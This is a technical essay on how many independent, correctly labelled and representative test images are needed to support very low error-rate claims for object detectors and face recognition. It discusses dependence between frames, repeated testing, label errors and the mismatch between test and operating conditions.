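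Patel and Jung set limits on the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames. They fixed limits of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ in advance, and added 0.05 and 0.1 to find out at what limit the tests would start to be conclusive. They selected each threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another, under both the same and different conditions. A test could show that the threshold met the limit, show that it exceeded the limit, or be inconclusive.

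The study used 3,769 frames from 45 drives in KITTI and 6,019 frames from 150 scenes in nuScenes, both public collections of recordings. Each nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, and its labelled frames are half a second apart.

At a limit of 10⁻², selecting a threshold takes at least 299 independent units. Testing it takes another 368, because the test allows only a 2.5 percent risk of wrongly declaring the limit met. There are enough frames for both steps, but only 150 nuScenes scenes and 45 KITTI drives. Patel and Jung could decide 168 of 240 outcomes when they counted frames, but only 5 when they counted recordings. All 5 were on nuScenes at the loosest limit, 0.1. At 10⁻³ there were too few frames as well, because selection alone takes 2,995 units.

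They consider the recording the right unit unless someone shows that frames are independent. Even recordings may not be independent, because some nuScenes scenes come from one continuous drive and share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

When frames were the unit, thresholds often failed after conditions changed. Thresholds selected for nearby cars and used on distant ones, or selected in clear weather and used in rain, exceeded the 0.1 limit for at least one uncertainty measure in at least four of five random divisions of the data. Thresholds moved from distant to nearby cars, or from rain to clear weather, met the limit every time. At the stricter limit of 10⁻², the only change that failed in all five divisions was moving a threshold on box disagreement from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector. No move between clear weather and rain produced a demonstrated failure at that limit.

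On KITTI, 34 percent of nearby detections were wrong, compared with 76 percent of distant ones, and the uncertainty measure was worse at separating right from wrong among the distant ones. A developer who watched only the usual score for this separation, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection, would have missed the effect of rain. In rain, the score rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9 to 17 percent, because more detections were wrong and they were spread differently over the frames.

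Some moved thresholds met the 10⁻² limit, but only by rejecting at least 71 percent of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a system can meet this limit by reporting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore want a second limit, on missed objects.

Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the 5 percent error probability does not hold for these comparisons. The consistent failures recurred when Patel and Jung kept each recording whole in one part of the data, while still counting frames, so they were probably not caused by near-identical frames appearing in both parts. The rain result is weaker evidence about rain itself, because it comes from 24 scenes that also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic.

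### Why face recognition can report one in a million

Face recognition programs decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their developers routinely report results at a *false match rate* (the share of photograph pairs showing different people that the program declares to be the same person) of one in a million. ROC (2025), for example, reports results at that rate for comparisons of visa and border photographs. The driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes cannot support a claim of an error rate nearly that low.

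N photographs of different people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about N²/2, so 100,000 photographs give about five billion comparisons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs this way. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, describe a visa test with roughly 10⁵ people and 10¹⁰ comparisons of different people. At a false match rate of 10⁻⁶, such a test produces thousands of false matches, enough to measure the rate.

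The pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in N − 1 of them. Someone with a very common kind of face may cause false matches with many others. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, work out the effect. With one photograph per person, the variance of the measured false match rate is about

2v/N² + 4c/N,

where v is the variance of a single comparison and c is the covariance of two comparisons that share a person. The first term falls with the square of the number of people. The second falls only with the number itself, so in a large enough test it dominates.

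The more the false match rate varies from person to person, the more reusing people in many pairs reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a test compares 100,000 people with each other, the average rate is 10⁻⁶, and the standard deviation of individual rates is ten times that average. The formula then gives an effective sample size of about 240 million, a twentieth of the five billion pairs. The 95 percent interval still extends only about 13 percent either side of the measured rate. With no assumption about c, testers could safely count only pairs that share nobody, and 50,000 such pairs without a false match would show only that the rate is below 6 × 10⁻⁵, at 95 percent confidence. Testers can do better with faces because they record enough false matches to estimate c, but they can't estimate r from a driving test without errors.

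Pairing does little to improve estimates of missed matches, where the program fails to recognise the same person in two photographs. Measuring these requires two pictures of one person, and the visa test has only about 10⁴ such comparisons. Even a program that recognised everyone would have an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ on its missed-match rate. Driving has no useful equivalent of pairing, because a detector processes each scene separately.

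Fogliato and colleagues compared six ways of computing an interval from such pairs. They tested the methods on artificial data with 50 people and five images each, and on samples from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs of 65,000 people. The ordinary Wilson interval, which treats all pairs as independent, was too narrow for false matches, and on the artificial data it contained the true rate less often as the number of people grew.

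The other common approach is the *bootstrap*. Testers draw new data sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and see how much the error rate varies among them. Two versions popular in face recognition also gave intervals that were too narrow for false matches. Two better versions, which resample people and treat the pairs between them consistently, worked when errors were common, but all four were unreliable when the error rate was near zero. If the original data contain no errors, no resampled set will contain any, so the interval will have zero width.

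Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval that uses the effective sample size, with a minimum so that this size doesn't become too small when there are few errors. The minimum is the number of people for missed matches and half that number for false matches. On the artificial data, this interval contained the true rate about as often as it should. On the police photographs, it sometimes did so less often, possibly because pictures taken on the same day shared a camera, a background or lighting, which would mean that pictures of different people were not independent either.

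NIST has long planned its tests around sample size. Its older fingerprint evaluation, *MINEX Evaluation Results*, used 125,000 comparisons of the same person's prints and treated a measured miss rate below 0.954 percent as showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate was below 1 percent. The normal approximation gives exactly this cut-off for 125,000 independent comparisons. If dependence between comparisons had reduced the effective sample size to a quarter of that, the cut-off would have been about 0.91 percent.

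NIST doesn't always use every possible pair of images in its face tests. For one analysis by race and sex, it drew on 8.2 million images but ran about three million comparisons of different people in each of six groups. The number of comparisons used to measure missed matches varied much more between groups, with nearly two million for Black men and 10,995 for Asian women. The evaluation continues under a new name and, as of October 2026, covers six kinds of comparison, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a developer's summary of its results.

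### Testing more than once on the same images

Developers usually train several networks, test them all on the same images and keep the best, or they test a system, improve it and test it again. They are more likely to keep a network that happens to do well on those images, so its test score tends to be better than its performance in use.

Suppose 20 candidate systems each have an error rate exactly at the limit L, and each is given a zero-failure test of 3/L images. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A developer who reports only the passing test will appear to have shown with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the limit.

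The usual correction for k comparisons is to divide the permitted risk δ by k. The zero-failure test then needs

n ≥ ln(δ/k) / ln(1 − L), or about ln(k/δ)/L

images. For 95 percent confidence this comes to 3.0/L for one system, 6.0/L for 20 and 9.9/L for 1,000. The correction works even if the candidates make similar errors, because the chance that any bad one passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Its cost rises slowly, so testing a thousand candidates honestly takes little more than three times the data for one. Patel and Jung apply the same rule to a safety argument that relies on several test outcomes.

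Dividing the risk isn't always necessary. To choose among 100 possible thresholds, Patel and Jung fix their order beforehand, test them from strictest to most permissive, and stop at the first failure. A bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has at most a 5 percent chance, so later ones add no risk. The method suits a setting that runs from cautious to permissive, but it can't help a team that keeps testing new versions until one passes, because that team continues after a failure.

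Testers also can't gain evidence by dividing the same data again. Patel and Jung repeated their analysis with five random divisions of the frames and point out that agreement among all five has the same error probability as a single result. Agreement shows only that the outcome didn't depend on one lucky division.

The correction is valid only if k includes every attempt, and it requires many more images when test results guide the next version. If testers report nothing but "failed" until a version passes, k attempts count as k systems. If they also report which of ten ranges the number of errors fell in, the second version can take ten forms and the third a hundred. Six attempts then amount to about 111,000 possible systems, and the test needs 14.6/L images. If the developers receive the failed images, they can train on them, and no practical correction remains, because a network that has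 memorised the test set will pass whatever its true error rate.

New images remove this last problem but not the first, because a team that tests 20 bad versions, each on new images, still has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one pass.

NIST limits the damage from reuse by running developers' programs itself and, according to its rules, accepting only one submission per developer every four calendar months to the main face tests. Many developers do return, and the March 2026 edition included new programs from half a dozen of them, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports. The edition that Grother and colleagues published in 2020 covers about 200 programs. Correcting for 200 programs raises the number of independent comparisons needed, with no failures, to support an error rate of 10⁻⁶ from 3 million to 8.3 million, still far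 fewer than the billions of pairs in the visa test. For a public collection such as KITTI, which researchers have used since 2012, nobody knows what k, the number to correct for, should be.

### Whether evidence survives a software update

Updating a network normally resets the count of test images to zero, because retraining can correct a thousand old errors and still introduce a new one on a kind of scene the network used to handle safely.

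Test recordings may still be usable after a software update, even if the old result no longer applies. If the camera is unchanged and the developers haven't used the test images to build the update, testers can run the new version on them and count it as one more comparison. This takes hours instead of years, because the images and labels already exist. But if the update changes how the car drives, it also changes what the camera records, so the old recordings become less representative of what the new version will encounter.

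Testers can also reuse part of the old result by comparing the two versions. The new error rate is at most the old error rate plus the rate at which the new version is wrong where the old one was right. To bound the second rate, testers can run both versions on new unlabelled images and have people judge only the images on which the answers differ. If they split a limit of 10⁻⁶ and the 5 percent risk equally between the two rates, they need about 7.4 million labelled images on which the old version makes no errors, and about 7.4 million unlabelled images on which the new version makes no new errors.

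This second set must be as large as any other test at that limit, but it needs almost no labelling, and a fleet could collect it by running both versions side by side. The labelled set must also be larger than the minimum from the start, so a developer who expects updates has to plan for them. The argument weakens with each update because the possible new errors add up. Evidence from the old version therefore applies to the new one only if the developer has tested the difference between them. Showing that the code changed only slightly isn't enough, because a small change in a network's weights can alter its answers on inputs nobody has checked.

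### Wrong labels

Testers count an error when the system's answer differs from the label, so a wrong label can make a right answer look like an error. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and the error-rate limit is 10⁻⁶, a perfect system will appear to make about 3,000 errors in three million images. Its measured error rate would be a thousand times the limit.

Wrong identity labels can make a face recognition program seem less accurate than it is. If a file holds pictures of two people under one name, a program that correctly tells them apart appears to have missed a match. Grother and colleagues report that the measured rates of missed matches fell substantially when NIST replaced its collection of police photographs with one whose identity labels were more reliable.

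Testers can remove such errors by rechecking every image where the system and the label disagree. At ten seconds an image, 3,000 images take a little over eight hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the whole set. But this check can only lower the error count, because it skips images where the label and the system make the same mistake.

Those shared mistakes can easily push the error rate above a limit as strict as 10⁻⁶. If the system repeats the label's mistake on only 1 percent of the 3,000 wrongly labelled images, it makes 30 hidden errors in three million images. That is a rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the system could repeat at most three of the 3,000 mistakes, even if it made no other errors.

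*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) drew attention to wrong labels. Among more recent audits of driving data, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images. Several people searched each image for anyone without a label, and at least 11 others judged what each box contained. The original set had 896 pedestrian labels. Excluding very small figures and regions that KITTI's makers had exempted from labelling, the recheck found 228 unlabelled pedestrians and 156 with badly placed boxes.

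The original labels missed 42 pedestrians entirely under the strictest criteria for what deserves a label, and 683 under the loosest. Some figures are so small or so well hidden that the annotators disagreed about them. Redefining which pedestrians count could therefore change a system's missed-detection rate by a large factor, even if the system stayed the same.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to four collections. KITTI and Cityscapes show street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday ones. The loose count includes every object that annotators thought more likely than not to belong to its class. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high with a probability of at least 0.8. All figures are percentages of the original number of labels:

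| Collection | Missing, loose | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

KITTI's 57.4 percent is high partly because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. The strict figures are harder to excuse. Even the lowest rate of missing labels, 2.4 percent, is far higher than one wrong label in 1,000.

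Missing labels also inflate the count of false alarms, because a correct detection of an unlabelled car is counted as one. Patel and Jung acknowledge this problem in their results. At one threshold, 1,536 of the accepted detections that they counted as wrong lay inside the camera image and had essentially no overlap with any labelled object. They did not measure how many of these were real cars.

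Other labelling errors make a system look worse than it is, because it is marked down for missing objects it could not have seen. An automated check described in *AutoVDC* (2025) found 39 wrong annotations in a KITTI test set. Some of these marked objects that were almost completely hidden in the camera image, though they may have been present in the laser data.

### When the label and the system share a mistake

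The KITTI recheck also indicates how often detectors miss what annotators missed. It found 330 missing or badly placed labels for pedestrians at least 25 pixels high whom the new annotators identified with high probability. Boxes proposed by the detector YOLOX would have exposed 186 of these errors, and boxes proposed by Cascade R-CNN would have exposed 260. Testers who looked only where the detector and the label disagreed would therefore have missed 44 percent of the errors with YOLOX and 21 percent with Cascade R-CNN. Penquitt and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detectors never proposing a box for those people. Under a strict limit, a shared fraction of perhaps a tenth of a percent could be tolerated.

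People and networks have some of the same difficulties, such as small, distant and half-hidden figures. Networks also learn from labels, so if annotators consistently leave out a certain kind of object, the network learns to leave it out too. A test labelled by the same annotators then counts the omission as correct.

Results on the corrected labels fit this explanation. Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false detections. On KITTI, switching from the original to the corrected labels lowered YOLOv8-L's score from 74.7 to 26.7 and RT-DETR-L's from 78.5 to 27.3. Both had been trained on the original labels. Grounding DINO, a general detector that hadn't been tuned to KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. On Cityscapes it moved from fourth to second, while on COCO and Pascal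 VOC only detectors adjacent in the ranking changed places. Part of the KITTI drop reflects the exempted regions, where the trained detectors had learned to follow the dataset's labelling rules, but missing a pedestrian is a safety failure even when those rules allow it.

Checking low-confidence detections as well can expose many shared mistakes. According to the 2026 audit, reviewers who checked every box that Grounding DINO proposed without a matching label, however low its confidence, would find 99.6 percent of the known label errors in Cityscapes and 99.99 percent in KITTI. But they would have to check more than 50 boxes for each error they found. Using a different detector from the one under test can also help expose shared mistakes, though two detectors trained on similar data may still overlook the same people.

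These percentages cover only the errors that the new annotation found, and the new annotation was incomplete. Experts searched samples of the relabelled images and estimated that 11.6 percent of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8 percent in Cityscapes still had no label. The narrower pedestrian recheck missed less, about 0.5 percent in a sample of 200 images, but that is still 5,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁶.

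Labels of this quality take a lot of work. The pedestrian recheck took an average of 104 seconds of human work to draw each box and 125 seconds to judge it. At that rate, labelling three million pedestrians would take about 190,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person. Reducing that work can make the labels worse, since Penquitt and colleagues found in 2025 that the low-quality checking methods introduced more label errors than they removed.

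Testers could audit a random sample of the images where system and label agree and calculate an upper bound on the rate of shared mistakes. To show that these occur in fewer than one image in a million, they would have to recheck about three million agreements and find none, using a method that almost never misses a mistake. No annotation in these studies is nearly that reliable. Carefully rechecked labels can be good enough for limits around 10⁻², but for 10⁻⁶ the ground truth has to come from something other than people looking at the same images, such as a surveyed runway position or a dummy that the testers placed on the track themselves.

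## What if the test images are not a random sample of what the system will meet?

The sample sizes so far assume that testers draw images at random from the operating conditions. If the test images are easier than those the system will meet, the measured error rate will be too low, even if the images are independent and correctly labelled. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that testers almost never sample at random, and that the resulting error is too large for a test set to support a safety claim. They are right about the danger, but their bound is a poor guide to its size, and testers can calculate a more useful bound.

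### How collectors choose test images

Goldman and Tsotsos start from the *target population*, which is every image the system could receive in use. In a random sample, chance decides which of these images end up in the test.

The makers of an image collection list classes, such as "dog" or "red car on a sunny day", and usually decide how many images each class should have. They then fill the classes from search engines or with their own cameras. Survey statisticians call this *quota sampling*. An interviewer who has to question fifty women under 30 and finds them in one shopping street is doing the same thing. The quota fixes how many young women take part but not which ones. With images, the people who take and upload the photographs decide which dogs appear, from what angle and in what light.

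A quota sample is reliable only if four assumptions hold. The variables that define the groups must account for who gets into the sample, selection within each group must be close to random, and the true size of each group must come from a trustworthy outside source. Finally, people who never take part must resemble those who do. For images, the last assumption means that scenes nobody photographed are about as easy for the system as those in the collection, which is hard to check without photographing them.

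Goldman and Tsotsos allow exceptions. A hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year has, in effect, a random sample of its own X-rays, provided they change little from year to year. Anyone who uses the same images as a sample for neighbouring hospitals has to assume that those hospitals take similar X-rays.

The best-known evidence that selection matters comes from 2019, when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR10, another standard collection, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Goldman and Tsotsos report that existing classifiers did much worse on the new images.

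### An exact formula for the error

To work out how much harm selection can do, Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics that Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived for samples of any kind. For a population of N images and a test of n,

test error rate − true error rate = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a true error rate of p. The *data defect correlation* ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between an image being in the test and the system getting it wrong. It is negative if collectors tend to pick images that are easy for the system.

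To derive the formula, we give each image in the population two numbers. The first is 1 if the image is in the test and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the system gets the image wrong and 0 if not. The difference between the test error rate and the true one equals the covariance of these two numbers divided by n/N, the share of the population in the test. The covariance is the correlation between the two numbers times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the first is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). Substituting these gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra, with no assumption about how the test images were chosen.

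In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N, which cancels the N under the square root. That is why pollsters can ignore the size of a country. When selection depends on the outcome, the two no longer cancel. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 US election. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as answers from 400 people drawn at random.

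Goldman and Tsotsos apply the formula to a test that contains half of all possible images, with a squared correlation of 0.01. The square root then equals 1 and the typical error is 0.1σ. A random sample of 100 images has the same typical error, σ/√100, which is 5 percentage points at the maximum variance of 1/4. For a population of 10²⁰ images, a test of 5 × 10¹⁹ would therefore be only as accurate as a random sample of 100. For tests of less than half the population, they give an upper bound on the typical error of about σ, whatever the number of images. They conclude that collecting more images cannot make up for a biased selection.

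Surveys can suffer losses this large. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations in the United States. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, its estimate had been about as accurate as one expected from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4 points. The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and did not contain the official figure.

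*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same pattern again in a poll before the 2024 US election. The poll's estimates of Trump's vote were off by more than 10 standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the usual interval in states with small samples, such as Vermont. These figures don't carry over to vision, because photographing street scenes involves no equivalent of refusing to answer a survey, but they show how a larger sample can make a biased result look more certain.

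### Does the argument hold for very low error rates?

The variance of 1/4 applies to a system that is wrong half the time. At an error rate of 10⁻⁶, σ is about 10⁻³, so the bound that Goldman and Tsotsos give shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001. This is still a thousand times the error rate, so even with the correct variance, the test set is useless for checking a limit of 10⁻⁶.

More seriously, the bound relies on a ceiling for the correlation that Meng states for outcomes that split evenly, and rare errors behave differently. If the system fails on one image in a million, a collector who picked only failures would measure an error rate of 100 percent, while one who picked only successes would measure zero, which is too low by just 10⁻⁶. A test can never understate an error rate by more than the rate itself, but this doesn't help testers much because they don't know the rate. If they allow for every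 possible way of choosing images, a test without errors is compatible with a system that fails on every image they left out.

A collector could produce these extremes only by knowing where the system fails and choosing images to match. The bound covers such collectors as well as ordinary ones, so its worst case comes from selection methods that nobody uses.

Goldman and Tsotsos's estimate that testers would need half the population to get within 5 percentage points also doesn't carry over to tests as small as real ones. It assumes a correlation of 0.1 between an image being in the test and the system getting it wrong. If the system gets half of all images wrong, that correlation is impossible when the test contains less than about 1 percent of them. By Meng's formula, the highest possible correlation is 0.1005 for a test with 1 percent of the images, and about 0.000003 for a test with a billion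 images out of 10²⁰. A correlation of 0.1 in the billion-image test would mean that the test error rate differed from the true one by about 16,000, but two rates can't differ by more than 1.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of survey methods, repeats the warning that a small correlation severely cuts the effective sample size when the population is large. That is true if the correlation stays the same as the population grows. For image collections, it is more natural to suppose that collectors favour some kinds of image by a fixed factor, for instance that they are three times as likely to record a given scene by day as by night. The correlation then shrinks in proportion to √(n/N), and the error in the test result depends on how strongly the selection favours images that the system gets right, not on n or N. Collecting more images in the same way therefore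 won't reduce the error, as Goldman and Tsotsos say, and the huge number of possible images doesn't increase it.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that assessors study how a network reaches its decisions rather than how accurate it is. This can expose a bad shortcut, such as recognising ships by the water around them, but it does not produce an error rate that can be compared with a limit.

### A bound based on how far the test differs from use

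Let u(x) be the probability of meeting input x in use, and t(x) the probability of drawing it for the test. Suppose no input is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, so that u(x) ≤ W t(x) for every x. Let e(x) be 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

error rate in use = Σ u(x) e(x) ≤ W Σ t(x) e(x) = W × error rate in the test conditions.

To show that the error rate in use is at most L, testers have to show that the rate in the test conditions is at most L/W. That takes about 3W/L images without an error, W times as many as a random sample from use would need. They still have to draw the images from the test conditions independently of one another.

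If night makes up 40 percent of use and 10 percent of the test, and the images are otherwise alike, W is 4. A limit of 10⁻⁴ then requires 120,000 error-free images instead of 30,000. That is a lot of images, but far fewer than half of all possible images. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) treats the same problem for protection systems, whose tests may contain each kind of demand in different proportions from real operation.

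The *total variation distance* τ is another measure of the mismatch, but it is less helpful at low error rates. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of conditions give to any one group of inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows that an error rate estimated for the wrong conditions can be off by as much as τ. In the night example τ is 0.3, so by this bound a system that never failed in the test could still fail on up to 30 percent of inputs in use. The W bound is much tighter because it also limits how rare any input can be in the test.

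W can grow quickly when conditions combine. If a test under-represents night by a factor of 3, rain by 4 and country roads by 5, and the three occur independently, then a rainy night on a country road is 60 times as likely in use as in the test. The bound also applies to features nobody thought to record, such as the height of the camera or the style of winter coats.

If an input could turn up in use but could never have entered the test, W is infinite. Photographs from the web have this defect, because an image that nobody uploaded had no chance of selection. Testers can deal with such inputs separately. If they make up a share s of use, and W holds for everything else, the error rate in use is at most

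s + W × error rate in the test conditions,

since the worst that can happen is that the system gets all of them wrong. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, s has to be below one in a million.

Careful statistics can't replace knowledge of W. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method that accepts some of a classifier's answers and rejects the rest. It divides a 5 percent risk among 315 candidate bounds, so it needs 171 accepted images without an error to support an error limit of 5 percent. The method still gives no guarantee if the images change arbitrarily. If some accepted images became three times as common in use, the same evidence would support only a 15 percent limit.

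Testers can't work out W from the test set alone because it contains only images that somebody selected. Meng makes the same point about ρ. Testers also need information about the images that nobody selected, and the most direct way to get it is to record the system's surroundings while it is in use.

### Recording at random

A carmaker could fit the final camera to cars that people already drive and run the new network in *shadow mode*, where it processes images without controlling anything. If the software saves images at moments chosen by a random number generator, W is 1 for the kind of use it records. The moments have to be random because saving only the seconds around hard braking would miss pedestrians whom both the driver and the network overlook. Many developers would still prefer those seconds because they are more interesting.

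Sampling images at random moments also avoids the near-identical images that make video clips uninformative. If 100,000 cars each supply 30 images from different days, those three million images are much closer to independent than three million from a few thousand drives. The sample also includes conditions that nobody listed, in proportion to how often they occur. Anything that makes up at least one in a million of the images in use has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once among three million.

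The sample represents only the driving it came from. It excludes cars whose owners refuse to share data, and it may miss images from a valley without a mobile signal. These gaps add to s. Replacing the driver also changes the images, since a person may slow down in fog or stay at home, while an automated taxi may keep driving. Before the system enters a new country, the developer has no driving there to record unless it sends cars.

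The objection that random samples are impractical is therefore strong for web photographs but weaker for a train line, an airport or a hospital, where one organisation controls the cameras. The expense comes from labelling the images, many of which are uneventful.

### Weighting by condition

Testers whose images have the wrong mix can sometimes correct the result. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on randomly chosen German cats and dogs would be 90.7 percent. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their accuracy on cats by 4/7 and their accuracy on dogs by 3/7.

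The W bound is much looser here. Dogs are 4.3 times as common in use as in the first tester's images, so a test error rate of 6 percent gives an upper bound of 26 percent in use, while the true rate is 9.3 percent. The bound is this high because it allows for all the errors being on dogs. Weighting does better because it uses the measured error rate for each animal.

When a test produces no errors, there are no differences to measure, and the two methods give almost the same answer. Suppose condition i makes up a share qᵢ of use and the test has nᵢ independent images of it, all without an error. If the error rate in condition i is pᵢ, the probability of this result is at most e^(−Σ nᵢpᵢ), which is below 5 percent when Σ nᵢpᵢ is more than about 3. So, with 95 percent confidence, Σ nᵢpᵢ is at most about 3, and the overall error rate, Σ qᵢpᵢ, is at most about 3 times the largest value of qᵢ/nᵢ.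 This equals 3W/n, with W calculated from the conditions.

Testers can use the formula to decide which images to add. Suppose a test has three million error-free images, 30,000 of which show rain at night, and rain at night makes up 5 percent of use. The upper bound is 5 × 10⁻⁶. Adding 120,000 images of rain at night would lower it to 10⁻⁶, provided the test has enough of everything else. Achieving the same bound by recording in the old proportions would take 12 million more images.

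Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply weighting by condition to a current object detector. They divide the operational design domain, the written description of where a system is allowed to operate, into "situations" such as fog at dawn or dusk. For each one they keep a running count of successes and failures. If the software can't tell which situation a failure occurred in, it divides the failure, for instance 0.8 to one and 0.2 to another. They tested the detector on images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes from four locations whose makers deliberately included varied weather. These are the results for labelled people, with 95 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals that treat each person as independent:

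| Situation | People | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 65% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% | 8–45% |

The overall figure has a narrow interval but is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. In a harbour town where a fifth of all pedestrians appeared in such fog, the detector would find about 57 percent of people if its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Given the interval for fog, that figure could be anywhere from 54 to 61 percent. The 22 people may also come from only a few images, in which case even that range is too narrow. In Patel and Jung's results, too, thresholds chosen in clear weather often failed in rain.

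Herd and colleagues report 25 percent for fog instead of 23 because their Bayesian method starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This starting point matters when there are few cases. A pessimistic one gives 22 percent for fog and an optimistic one gives 28, while the clear daytime figure barely changes.

Their combined estimate for all situations is 65.3 percent, the same as the unweighted one, because they took the frequency of each situation from the test images. The method did reveal more uncertainty, but weighting can't correct the mix of situations in a collection unless the frequencies come from another source.

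Wiesbrock proposes building a separate model of the frequencies. An engineer lists the objects and conditions on a railway line, for example, and states how common each is and how they depend on each other. Skiers, for instance, are unlikely in hot, dry regions. Software then calculates a probability for every combination. Testers can draw new test cases from the model or use it to reweight old results, as long as they have at least one case for every combination that occurs with appreciable frequency. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models gave better results than the usual practice of testing combinations evenly. But errors in the frequencies carry over into the weighted result, and the report's railway model treats all train and car speeds as equally likely and leaves out that drivers slow down near crossings.

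Weighting also depends on the mix of images within each condition. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians on lit streets at night and 2 percent on unlit roads. If 90 percent of the night test images show lit streets, the measured error rate at night is 0.29 percent. If only half of real night driving is on lit streets, the true rate is 1.05 percent. Even perfect weights for day and night would not correct this underestimate. Wiesbrock therefore wants engineers to keep dividing conditions until the failure rate is the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources.

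The vaccine surveys also show that weighting can leave a large error. One of them, with about 75,000 answers per round, used weights for age, sex, education, race and state, and still overestimated uptake by 14 percentage points. The people who answered evidently differed from those who didn't in ways these variables didn't capture.

### Rare and unlisted conditions

Dividing conditions more finely soon leaves some of them with hardly any images. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 combinations. In the CUBICS experiment, the test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations to reduce the problem, but this again assumes that the situations in a group are alike.

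A condition's rarity alone does not necessarily make it much harder to show that a system meets an overall limit. By the formula for error-free tests, if a condition makes up one in 100,000 images in use, testers need only 30 test images of it for a limit of 10⁻⁶. The difficulty is finding those 30, which takes about three million random recordings, and knowing how common the condition is. If it is three times as common as the testers believe, the upper bound may be a third of what it should be.

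Conditions missing from the list are a bigger problem, because they have no weight. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe a systematic attempt at such a list. Nine computer vision experts spent a year going through light sources, the air, objects, the camera and the algorithm, asking what could go wrong with each. They listed more than 900 hazards, including glare and transparent objects. The aim was to replace a million kilometres of driving with the right 100 kilometres. Such a list is a sensible way to look for failures, but we can't estimate an error rate from it without knowing how often each hazard occurs.

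Experts traditionally write operational design domains by hand, early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data instead. This could catch conditions that the experts forgot, but it may miss those that the recordings also lack.

To show that unlisted conditions make up less than one in a million images, testers would have to examine about three million random images from use and find none outside the list. The error test itself requires as many, so they could run it directly on those images, although checking whether a scene fits the list may be quicker than labelling every object in it. At limits around 10⁻³, a few thousand random images are enough, and weighting becomes much more practical.

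A developer can also forbid operation in conditions that the test doesn't cover, such as snow. This removes those conditions from the sum only if a detector of unfamiliar images reliably recognises them and the rest of the system can stop the vehicle safely.

### When conditions change after release

Even a perfectly random sample represents only the conditions at the time of the test, and these can change. Cities get new kinds of scooter, cameras age, and hospitals buy different scanners. If a condition grows from 1 percent of use to 10 percent after the test, W rises from 1 to 10, and evidence that supported a limit of 10⁻⁶ now supports only 10⁻⁵. A kind of vehicle that didn't exist during the test makes W infinite.

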